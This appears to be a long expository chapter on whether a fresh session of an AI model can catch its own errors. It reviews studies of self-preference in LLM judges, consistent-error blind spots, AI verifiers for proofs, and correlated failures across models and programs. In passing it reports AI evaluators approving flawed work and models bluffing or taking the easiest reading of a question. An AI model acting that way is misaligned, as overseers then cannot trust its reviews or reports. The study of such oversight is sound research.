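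A strong model today would probably know about 341, but it may hold similar false beliefs. If the weights lead the model to accept the lemma in every session, a fresh copy can check the rest of the proof carefully, try the lemma on a few small numbers and find nothing wrong. A short program that tested the first thousand numbers would expose the error, but the copy has no particular reason to run it, just as the writer of the bus report had none to go back to the table.

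*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such errors self-consistent. To test for them, the model answers a question 16 times, once by taking the most probable token at each step and 15 times with some randomness. The error is self-consistent if all 16 answers are wrong and mean the same thing. This test is strict enough to exclude many errors that would still turn up in most new sessions. For example, a model that gave the same wrong answer 90% of the time would repeat it in all 15 random samples only about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵).

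Reviewing an answer is a different task from answering the question again, so a model that always gets the question wrong might still detect the flaw when given a worked solution. Tsui's small models rarely did, even when the solution appeared in a user's message.

### Choosing one's own answer

Researchers have studied shared taste mostly as self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. In the usual test, a fresh copy of the model compares two unsigned answers, one of which the model wrote earlier. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly.

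However, a model that picks its own answer may be right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their answers with those of seven others on maths, factual questions and code, where the researchers could check which answers were correct. The better a model was at the task, the more often it preferred its own answer, and this preference was mostly justified. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the times it preferred its own.

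When Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. A model with this bias can still be right most of the times it prefers its own answer, because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose it compares 100 pairs of answers. Its own answer is right in 95 pairs, and it picks that answer in 92 of them. In the other five, its own answer is wrong, but it picks it in four. It has then chosen its own answer 96 times and been right in 92 of those, or 96%, yet it has missed four of its five errors. Such a judge would work well for choosing the better of two answers but poorly for finding the maker's errors.

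### A baseline for uncertainty

A model judging answers to a question it got wrong may not know enough to recognise the right one. It might then choose the wrong answer about as often no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier studies mistook much of this uncertainty for self-preference.

Their baseline replaces the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer to the same question from another model. The opposing answer stays the same. Since neither answer is now the judge's own, any votes for the wrong one must have another cause. What remains after subtracting these votes is the self-preference:

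self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

For tasks without a single right answer, such as summaries, "wrong" means that neutral judges preferred the opposing answer. Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to 16 models and nine datasets, repeating the experiments of four earlier studies. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference and left 10.4%. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The average conceals large differences:

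| Judge and task | Picks its own wrong answer | Picks another model's wrong answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

These are average probabilities of a vote, so the 54.1% isn't directly comparable with the 86% of final verdicts that Chen and colleagues reported. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B still showed clear self-preference on some tasks, though the first row is based on only 20 problems. The last row comes from a repeat of the experiment by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. GPT-4 judged its own inferior summaries more harshly than other models'.

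The baseline assumes that the two wrong answers are equally bad. But one could contain a more obvious mistake, or the judge could favour its own answer because it agrees with the conclusion. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were noisier but similar.

The objection refutes the claim that most measured self-preference is favouritism, but it does not make a fresh copy a better reviewer. If Qwen2.5-72B picks its own wrong maths answer 54% of the time, it misses a flaw each time. About 34 of those 54 percentage points would remain if another model had made the error, so the judge would still be wrong in about a third of cases without any favouritism.

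Self-preference isn't universal either. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models compare answers that two other models had scored as about equally good. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43% for comparable answers by others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. A fresh copy of Claude might therefore judge the author's work too harshly, although a preference between two sound answers doesn't show how often a model would report a flaw that isn't there.

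### Recognition or familiarity

The remaining self-preference has two main explanations. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) attributed the preference to familiarity. They argued that models favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it, and that their own text is usually the easiest to predict.

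The standard measure of predictability is perplexity. As a model reads a text, it gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token)

If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. If it gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4.

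In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four model families rated answers by their own and other families, but never answers they had written themselves. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to it, with an average log-probability of −0.69 (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) for text from other families. Judges supported an answer 6.7 percentage points more on average if it came from their own family. When the researchers adjusted for predictability, the statistical effect of shared family shrank by 61%. They don't take this as proof that familiarity caused the preference, because models in the same family may share other tastes that correlate with familiarity.

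Pombal, Rei and Martins examined both explanations in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). In rubric-based grading, a judge checks a list of yes-or-no criteria instead of giving an overall score. For code, each criterion was whether a program would pass a particular test, which the researchers could settle by running the test. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed failures from unrelated models. A ratio above 1 indicates self-preference, even when the criteria are completely objective.

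GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as other models' failures. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B. GPT-5 can't have passed more than 100% of its own failures, so it passed at most about 5% of other models', and even a moderate rate for its own would give a high ratio. Its failures were also harder to spot than most. But when Pombal and colleagues compared outputs that were about equally hard to judge, its ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups. It was zero in the easiest group.

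They then asked nine open models whether each output was their own. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judges recognised as theirs and 0.72 for those they didn't. The bias remained when they compared outputs with similar perplexity, and the ratio for code was 1.48 even among the most predictable quarter of outputs. This seems to favour recognition over familiarity as the explanation, but a quarter of all outputs is a broad group, and a judge's own code may still have been the most predictable within it.

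Another possible explanation for the recognition result is that a judge claims a program as its own because the program looks good, and passes it for the same reason. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* and found that they tended to attribute to themselves whichever text they thought was better. The models were good at telling their own text from a weaker model's, but did worse than chance against much stronger models. Their accuracy also depended on how the researchers asked, and was usually higher when they chose between two texts than when they judged one alone. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether models can recognise their own text.

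St. Amand and colleagues tested whether recognizing their own text makes models prefer it. They trained three small models to identify their own text and then had them rank answers from several models. Two of the three tended to move their own answers up, by up to 0.76 and 0.45 places, while the third mostly moved its own down. The researchers also trained two of the models to claim another model's text as their own. GPT-OSS 20B then ranked that model's answers 1.14 places higher, and the second model showed a shift of 0.33 places.

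This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed what the models recognised and their preference changed too. However, the training may have taught the models to pick a certain kind of text, whatever the question. If so, we would expect the effect to be largest when the training task most resembled the ranking task, and it was.

### What a label can do

Chae and colleagues avoided differences in writing style by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated all the sets on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had chosen each one. Their tastes were recognisable enough that a simple classifier could tell about half the time which of the ten had chosen a set.

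Seven of the ten models rated their own sets higher on average, but other judges tended to rate those sets highly too. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that used little of the scale, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a model's own choices should be the most familiar to it. But perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and the sentences a model chooses may not be any easier for it to predict.

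Judges rated a set 0.43 points higher when the prompt described it as "your own selection" than when it described the same set as coming from "another language model". This difference didn't depend on who had really chosen the set. Six of the ten judges gave higher ratings with the first label, and lower ratings with the second, than with no label.

Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, found that labels had little effect on ratings of code. The two results may differ less than they seem to, because in a second experiment by Chae and colleagues, with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall rating by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and lowered the feasibility rating by 0.1. The small differences in the code ratings are consistent with an effect of this size. In any case, a user can avoid the label effect by not telling the fresh copy whose work it is.

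### Doing a sum and checking it

A fresh copy can also miss an error because it can't check the work, even when it can do the task itself. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Validation Gap* with four small models and some very easy sums. The models often noticed an error when the sum and the final answer disagreed, as when a solution states that 5 + 8 = 16 but concludes that Jane has 13 apples. If the solution instead concludes that she has 16 apples, the error is consistent, and all four models had great difficulty detecting errors of this kind. Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell from about 60% to 12%, although every model could work out all of the sums correctly.

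The researchers looked inside the models to find out why. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. In the lower and middle layers, the researchers found components that compare the digits of the two numbers and respond when they match. The correct sum becomes available only in higher layers, too late for this comparison, so the models were checking only whether the solution was consistent with itself. Similarly, comparing the bus report's summary with its table would not reveal an error if the writer had put the same false figures in both.

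When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied information from a high layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B back into a low one, its accuracy on consistent errors rose by about 81 points. So the model already had the information it needed but wasn't using it for the check. Because this flaw is in the weights, a new session would have it too. But the models had to give their verdict immediately, and a model that first writes out its own calculation can avoid the problem by comparing its result with the solution. The study covered only single-digit addition and models with fewer than four billion weights, so it doesn't show that today's large models have the same flaw.

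*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) suggests that stronger models can be worse at correcting themselves because they make fewer but "deeper" errors, which Li calls the error depth hypothesis. A model that rarely makes arithmetic mistakes will mostly fail by misunderstanding the problem, and it is likely to misunderstand it again on rereading.

The catch rate could then fall even if the model became no worse at reviewing. The reviewer in the earlier example caught 80% of slips and no mistakes. If a maker produced 15 of each, that reviewer would find 40% of the flaws. If a better maker produced 3 slips and 12 mistakes, the same reviewer would find only 16%.

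Li tested three older models on 500 school maths problems. DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest, got 94% right and corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17%) when asked to check its work. GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 (27%) and Claude 3 Haiku 43 of 148 (29%). If DeepSeek-Chat had corrected three more errors, it would have matched GPT-3.5's rate. The gap was much clearer when the models had up to three rounds to check and solve the problem again. DeepSeek-Chat then corrected 20% of its errors, GPT-3.5 68% and Claude 3 Haiku 61%.

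The strongest model's errors therefore do seem to have been harder to correct, at least among these three models. The claim that they were deeper is not well supported, because the models classified their own errors. GPT-3.5 classified 62% of its errors as calculation errors, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-Chat. But Claude 3 Haiku classified only 37% of its errors that way, and it corrected about as many of its errors as GPT-3.5 did. DeepSeek-Chat's errors may also have been harder to correct simply because it had already solved all but the hardest problems.

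## Review in a fresh context

A fresh copy of the model is easy to start, whatever it still shares with the maker. Song calls a review in a new session Cross-Context Review and divides it into four steps. First, a user and a model produce the work in one session. The user then exports the finished file without the conversation. In a new session, the user gives the model only the file and a fixed set of questions. Finally, the user takes the findings to the original session, or to another new one, and has the work revised.

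In the prompt, Song asks the reviewer whether the facts are right, whether any parts contradict each other, whether the work would function where people will use it, whether a reader could misunderstand it, and whether anything is missing. The reviewer must say where each flaw is and why it is a flaw, so the user can check the finding. The session that produced the work often runs to 50,000 tokens or more, while the file and the prompt together take about 5,000, so a review in a new session may cost less than continuing the old conversation. Even a two-week break doesn't give a human writer as fresh a view of the work.

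In the last step, the maker decides what to do with the findings, which brings back some of the production context. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports on pipelines in which one model answers a question, a reviewer accepts or rejects the answer, and the first model revises it. When the model reviewed its own answers, it rejected 35% of the correct ones, 18 in all. The revision kept the correct answer in 15 of those cases and changed it to a wrong one in the other three, so the maker filtered out most of the reviewer's mistakes. But a maker who weighs each finding against the reasons behind the draft can also dismiss a real flaw, as the bus writer would by replying that ridership rose in every quarter. Only 15% of the self-review's rejections led to a repaired answer.

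### What to tell the reviewer

Discarding the conversation still leaves the choice of what to tell the reviewer. If the prompt explains why the writer thinks the fare cut brought in more riders, the reviewer starts from the same explanation. But a reviewer given only the report can't know that the town council asked for figures by route, and won't notice that they are missing.

*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) tested this trade-off on 47 software designs. The researchers left three decisions out of each design document. One fresh reviewer saw only the document. Another also received a scripted conversation, presented as its own earlier exchange, and found about one more of the three missing decisions per document. The two caught a similar share of the flaws visible in the document, so the production context did little damage there. It might do more in ordinary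 use, because the reviewer hadn't taken part in the scripted conversation, and Khullar and colleagues found that models were usually most lenient when they had written the work themselves.

The study recommends two separate reviews. A cold read tests what a reader can learn from the document alone, and a review against the recorded decisions tests whether the document contains what it should. The bus writer could ask one session whether the report explains every fall in ridership, then give another session the council's request and ask whether the report meets it. A multi-stage procedure caught no larger share of the flaws than one fresh review with clear directions, though it took five times as much machine time.

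The kind of context the user passes on also matters. Requirements describe what the work should do, whereas the maker's reasons are arguments that it already does it. In Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, the reviewer sees the code changes and the criteria, but not the reasoning behind the changes. To check the code against a plan, the guide advises users to name the work, the plan and what counts as a finding, and to ask the reviewer to report only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

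Even neutral background can make a review worse. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark for reviews of code changes, models received one of three fixed packages. The smallest, limited to 2,000 tokens, contained the change and a summary of its purpose. The second added information about how the code runs, and the third, limited to 2,500 tokens, added information about its tests. Performance fell with each addition. None of this material defended the change, so the maker's reasons can't explain the fall. The researchers think the models had trouble attending to the right parts of what they received.

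Badly chosen background may simply be useless. An error analysis in *AACR-Bench* (2026), another code review benchmark, examined cases where a search program chose related code for the reviewer. The program often picked the wrong code, and the reviewer then reliably caught only what was visible in the change itself, such as spelling errors and style violations. The researchers see this as an argument for letting the reviewer look things up as needed. For the bus report, that would mean giving the new session access to the ridership database and the council's request instead of pasting in everything the writer had collected.

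### Thirty files and 150 planted errors

The most direct test of a fresh session is Song's experiment with planted errors, which first appeared in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had also written the 30 files, all in Korean. Each file contained five errors, which matched the five questions in the prompt. In one file, a function for counting business days treated Saturday as a working day. Another file, a presentation, credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created.

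The same model reviewed each file under four conditions, with three runs of each, for 360 reviews in all. These are the revised results:

| Review | What the model could see | Findings per file | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The file | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | The whole conversation | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The file and the original prompt | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
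| Same session, repeated | The conversation and a first review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

(Song calculated F1 for each review and then took the average, so the last column differs slightly from what the formula gives for the average precision and recall.)

The fresh session ranked first, but only its lead over the repeated review was statistically significant (p = 0.004). Its lead over the fresh session with the request narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), and its lead over a single same-session review was far from significant.

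The first version of the paper had claimed significant leads over all three and said that the ranking was the same in every run. But the tests had used only the first run, and the fresh session didn't come first in either of the others:

| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session, once | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded (19.4%) |
| Fresh session with the request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
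| Same session, repeated | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

Song excluded one run after going back to the records. The Claude session that coordinated the experiment had transcribed each review into a structured file, and nobody had kept the model's raw output. In the excluded run, 92% of the descriptions of errors appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, so Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited reviews. Including this run would have made the fresh session's lead over a single same-session review statistically significant (p = 0.043). The other runs don't show the same sign of trouble, but Song calls them unverified too.

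Even the result that held up is less certain than its p-value suggests. The fresh session beat the repeated review by 18.5 points in the first run and 2.5 in the second, but lost by 0.2 in the third, so almost 90% of its average lead comes from the first run. The test compared averages for the 30 files, so it shows that the lead didn't depend on a few of them, but not whether the first run was unusual.

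The instructions may also have put the repeated review at a disadvantage, because they asked the model to focus especially on parts it hadn't pointed out before. The repeated review listed about as many findings as a single one, which suggests that its score covers only the second list. If so, a model that followed the instructions got no credit for what it had caught the first time. *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song's follow-up, has figures for a fairer comparison, in which an error counts if either of two reviews caught it. In the first run, a single review and a repeated same-session review together caught 35.3% of the planted errors. Two fresh reviews together caught between 30.0% and 42.7%, depending on which two runs are combined. The fresh sessions therefore had no clear advantage, although these figures ignore false alarms, where the repeated review did worst.

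The reviews also differed in language. According to the revised paper, both kinds of fresh session wrote their reviews in English, while the original sessions continued in Korean. The follow-up instead reports that 20 of the 30 fresh reviews in the first run were in English and that the reviews in the other conditions were mostly in Korean. English might have helped, because models often reason better in it. But the program that matched findings to planted errors compared their wording with a Korean answer key, so it may have missed some correct findings written in English, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

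The matching program was crude in other ways. It counted any finding on exactly the right line as a catch, whatever the finding said, and it counted a report of a real flaw that Song hadn't planted as a false alarm. Both are reasons not to take the absolute percentages too seriously.

In the follow-up, when two fresh reviews covered the same file, both found an average of 52.2% of the errors that at least one of them found. For a fresh review and a same-session review, the average was 59.9%. So leaving out the conversation didn't noticeably change which errors the model found, as one would expect if most of its misses came from the weights.

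Khullar and colleagues' code ratings are better evidence than Song's data for using a fresh session to find a model's own errors, although the ratings come from judging whole fixes, not from searching for flaws.

The fresh session that also saw the original request did worse than the one that saw only the file. The follow-up made the same comparison with three models from other companies. Withholding the request barely changed the F1 score of the strongest model, GPT-5.4 (32.3% with the request, 32.1% without), but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 26.8% to 29.0% and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.0% to 27.0%. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews with no findings. Song suggests that a reviewer who can't check the work against a list of requirements has to judge it on its merits.

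That may be true, but the experiment gave reviewers little chance to benefit from seeing the user's request. Most of the planted errors, like the working Saturday, are errors whatever the user asked for. Reviewers who had the request would have had an advantage with flaws that can't be recognised without it, such as a tutorial written for the wrong audience.

### Errors in the paper itself

Song also used the method on the paper. A fresh session reviewed the first draft and found 15 errors, including two serious contradictions between the abstract and the tables. After Song corrected these errors, another fresh session found ten more, all in the references. Three entries had invented co-authors, four had wrong initials, and three works cited in the text were missing from the list.

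The first reviewer had overlooked all ten, but the two reviewers had different tasks. The first checked numbers, logic and structure, while the second concentrated on the references. Asking the first reviewer about the references might have worked as well, so the result doesn't show that the paper needed a second fresh context.

After both reviews, the published paper still falsely stated that the ranking held in all three runs. It also said that the self-correction blind spot grows from 45.2% to 79.2% as tasks become more complex, and credited these figures to Tsui, whose paper doesn't contain them. Song later found both errors by checking the records of the experiment and comparing every citation with its source. A reviewer who sees only the paper can't do this, so they can't tell an invented percentage from a real one. A reviewer in a fresh context has even less to check the paper against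 than the maker had.

### Verifiers for mathematical proofs

Systems that write mathematical proofs have used fresh reviewers to look for errors that models actually made. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that a session that both wrote and checked a proof tended to accept its own flawed arguments. They then moved the check to a separate call of the same model, without the prover's reasoning in its context, but the checker still often missed subtle flaws. They attributed this to reasoning habits that the two calls shared. They report no error rates for either setup, so it is unclear how much the separation helped.

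Their final design keeps the separate calls but gives the verifier a much more specific task. The verifier sees only the proof and the original problem. It first compares the statement proved with the original, word by word, because models sometimes made a problem easier by adding an assumption or proving only a special case. It then checks whether the proof covers every part of the problem, whether each cited theorem exists and applies, and whether the parts together prove the main claim. Another verifier checks the proof step by step only if it passes this first review.

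With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, 17 of 214 candidate proofs passed, and experts in the relevant fields upheld all 17. The sample is small. If 16% of the proofs the verifier accepts were flawed, a sample of 17 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no flawed ones. The 197 rejected candidates are arguably more informative. These were research problems with no known solution, so most of the rejected proofs were probably flawed. In that case, the verifier rejected at least a hundred flawed proofs and accepted none. It may also have rejected sound proofs, but the experts reviewed only the ones it accepted, so how often it did so is unknown.

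A fresh reviewer can evidently be useful even when it shares the prover's weights, but it is less clear which part of the design makes it useful. On two of the problems, An and colleagues removed several components to see what would go wrong. Without the citation check, for example, one proof relied on a theorem found only in unpublished notes. But they never tested the structured verifier with access to the prover's reasoning, which would have shown what the fresh context contributed.

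Rethlas, another proof-writing system, deliberately gives its generator and verifier different information. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* that both ran on GPT-5.4. The generator keeps a record of its examples, plans and failed attempts, which helps it make progress without repeating old mistakes. That record would mislead the verifier, which starts afresh with every submission. Liu (2026) explains in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the verifier sees the written proof and the references but nothing of how the proof came about. It returns a list of errors and gaps with hints for repairing them, and the cycle ends only when it finds none.

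The Rethlas verifier rejected every draft from three runs of the system on a problem about matroids, which are abstract structures in combinatorics. But it can miss errors, and in one case the citation rules helped cause the error it missed. Rethlas requires the generator to quote in full every theorem it borrows. One theorem it needed was in a copyrighted book, so the generator instead cited a survey article that states only part of the result. That citation was still in the finished proof.

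*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) contains the longest discussion of why separation might work. It describes Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for mathematical research, which has a generator, a verifier and a reviser that all use Gemini. Feng, Trinh and colleagues observed that a model recognised flaws it had overlooked once they separated its final answer from the reasoning that preceded it and added suitable prompts. They suggest that training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, or that the long reasoning may act as supporting evidence and make a wrong solution look more probable than it is. The second explanation is close to the idea that the production context misleads the maker, but they tested neither. They also made the separation and the prompt changes together, so the observation doesn't show what either would do alone.

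Aletheia did better than Deep Think, a system that uses the same base model but has no separate verifier. Aletheia scored 93% on 30 olympiad-style problems, more than Deep Think scored with any amount of computation that Feng and colleagues tried. Deep Think also solved only 8 of 13 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, even with about twice the computation, but this comparison is unfair to Deep Think because Feng and colleagues chose those 13 problems because Aletheia had solved them. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the fresh check, since Aletheia also revises its solutions.

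A larger trial on Erdős's problems shows that a verifier like this can approve many flawed answers. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems that a public database listed as open, and it returned 212 answers that its verifier had approved. Of the 200 that mathematicians could grade, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed, 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, and only 13 solved the intended problem.

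Part of the contrast with QED's 17 out of 17 may be due to the models, because this trial used an early version of Gemini 3 that was substantially weaker than the one Google had a few months later. Repeated attempts also make a verifier's task harder. A system that keeps revising until the verifier approves gives a flawed proof several chances to get through. Suppose a verifier misses only 5% of flawed proofs, its misses are independent, and the generator submits five flawed proofs for each problem it can't solve. The chance that at least one of the five passes is

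1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Across almost 700 problems that the solver can't solve, this verifier would approve about 155 flawed answers. The 5% and the five attempts are invented, but they show that a verifier could look excellent on single proofs and still approve a list of answers like Aletheia's.

Giving the reviewer the requirements may not help with the 50 misread questions, which are a different kind of failure. Feng and colleagues note that the model tends to read an ambiguous question in whichever way makes it easiest to answer. A fresh copy given the exact wording may well read it the same way. QED's word-by-word comparison catches a proof that has changed the question, but it wouldn't catch a misreading that leaves the wording unchanged.

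### Making a fresh reviewer stricter

Anthropic found a related weakness in 2026 experiments where Claude built websites and complete applications. When an agent judged its own work, it confidently praised results that a person would have called mediocre. The engineer who ran the experiments then split the work between a generator and a separate evaluator. This helped, but the evaluator was still lenient. In early runs it identified real problems, then decided they didn't matter much and approved the work.

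The engineer dealt with this by reading the evaluator's logs, looking for judgments that seemed wrong, and changing its instructions. Getting acceptable results took several rounds, but was still much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. That seems plausible, since one can tell an evaluator to be suspicious without making the generator overly cautious. However, the comparison rests on one engineer's experience, and the same engineer decided which judgments were correct.

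The experiments also showed one way to brief the reviewer. Before each coding stage, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. One stage had 27 criteria. The evaluator then operated the running application through a browser, as a user would. Because the agents settled the criteria before the code existed, they couldn't tailor them to excuse its flaws. However, the generator helped write the criteria, so if both agents had misunderstood a requirement, the review would not have corrected the mistake.

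Another way to make a reviewer stricter is to divide up the review, and here there are measurements. OSVerify, a system for checking proofs that Liu describes, uses one agent to go through a solution piece by piece and propose possible errors. Another agent then considers each proposed error and decides whether it is real and how much it matters. This allows the first agent to be suspicious without flooding the user with false alarms. The developers compared this with a single verdict and with a majority vote of 16 verdicts. All three methods used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, which they chose because it was weak for the task, and all had to pass at least 95% of the correct solutions. The table shows the share of flawed solutions that each caught:

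| Set of solutions | Single verdict | Vote of 16 | OSVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 0% | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| Hard2Verify | 54.4% | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 0% | 35.9% | 58.0% |

A zero means the method could stay within the limit on false alarms only by approving everything. OSVerify also beat voting when both used the same number of tokens, so extra computation doesn't explain its lead. The model hadn't written these solutions, so the test doesn't cover a model's bias towards its own work. It does show that a fresh reviewer's method can make a large difference even when the weights stay the same.

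Liu gives an example from a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Twelve independent rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one that affected three places in the draft and suggested a fix. Here a better procedure helped more than twelve fresh contexts, which fits the table, though this is a single case and Liu works on these systems.

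Stricter reviews cost more, and they aren't always worth it. In one of Anthropic's comparisons, Claude Opus 4.5 built a program for making video games. A single agent produced a game that didn't respond to the controls. The full system, which included a planner and an evaluator, produced one that the engineer could play, at more than 20 times the cost. The improvement can't all be attributed to the evaluator, because the planner also turned a one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features.

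When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer dropped the separate stages and ran the evaluator only after the generator had finished. The evaluator became an unnecessary expense on tasks that the new model could do reliably by itself, but it still helped on harder ones. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything.

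The evaluator can become less valuable without getting worse at finding flaws, if fewer drafts are flawed. The strong reviewer in the earlier example, who stopped 24 of 30 flawed drafts, would stop only 4 if 5 were flawed, and each review would cost the same. Anthropic's results are engineering observations from a handful of builds, without controlled comparisons, so they don't show when the evaluator stops being worth its cost.

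## Review by someone else, and how independent it is

A second reviewer is useful only for catching flaws that the first one missed. Suppose a long report contains 100 flaws, and the writer and a colleague each miss 40 of them. If their misses are independent, the colleague also misses 40% of the writer's 40, so 16 flaws remain. If they miss the same flaws, all 40 remain.

The general formula is

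P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. The square roots are standard deviations, counting each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. With two miss rates of 40%, the formula becomes 0.16 + 0.24ρ:

| Correlation | Flaws both miss | Flaws the colleague adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 12 |
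| 1 | 40 | 0 |

Two people who have never met can still tend to miss the same flaws, because some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose 50 of the 100 flaws are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other 50 are hard and each reviewer misses 70%. Each reviewer then misses 40 in all. Even if their misses are independent within each group, they will on average miss 25 of the same flaws (0.5 easy and 24.5 hard), which is a correlation of about 0.38. Replacing the colleague with someone from a quite different background would not reduce this part of the correlation.

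### Programs that failed together

Engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, a method meant to make software safer. Separate teams write the same program, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the output most of them agree on. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong at once.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9% of the time. (Most did better than their own programmers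 had estimated.)

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times, given how often each one failed. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the inputs eight programs failed together. Some of the shared failures involved programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases at the limited precision the program used.

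About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem lead different people to make the same mistake, or that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. If the second explanation also holds for reviews, the flaws that survive a first review will tend to be ones the next reviewer also misses.

The experiment covered one small problem, and the students wrote programs rather than reviewing them. Proponents of N-version programming criticized it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But the main result has held up in at least one close repetition. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the initial tests. On 429 of a million inputs,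 two or more of these programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

Many of these programs computed the circle that passes through three points, when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different agent system helped only a little. When both faulty programs came from the same system, 34 of 52 pairs (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55%) when they came from different systems.

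Redundancy still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting couldn't remove the shared error, and the worst trios still failed 419 times.

### Models that give the same wrong answer

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different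 companies.

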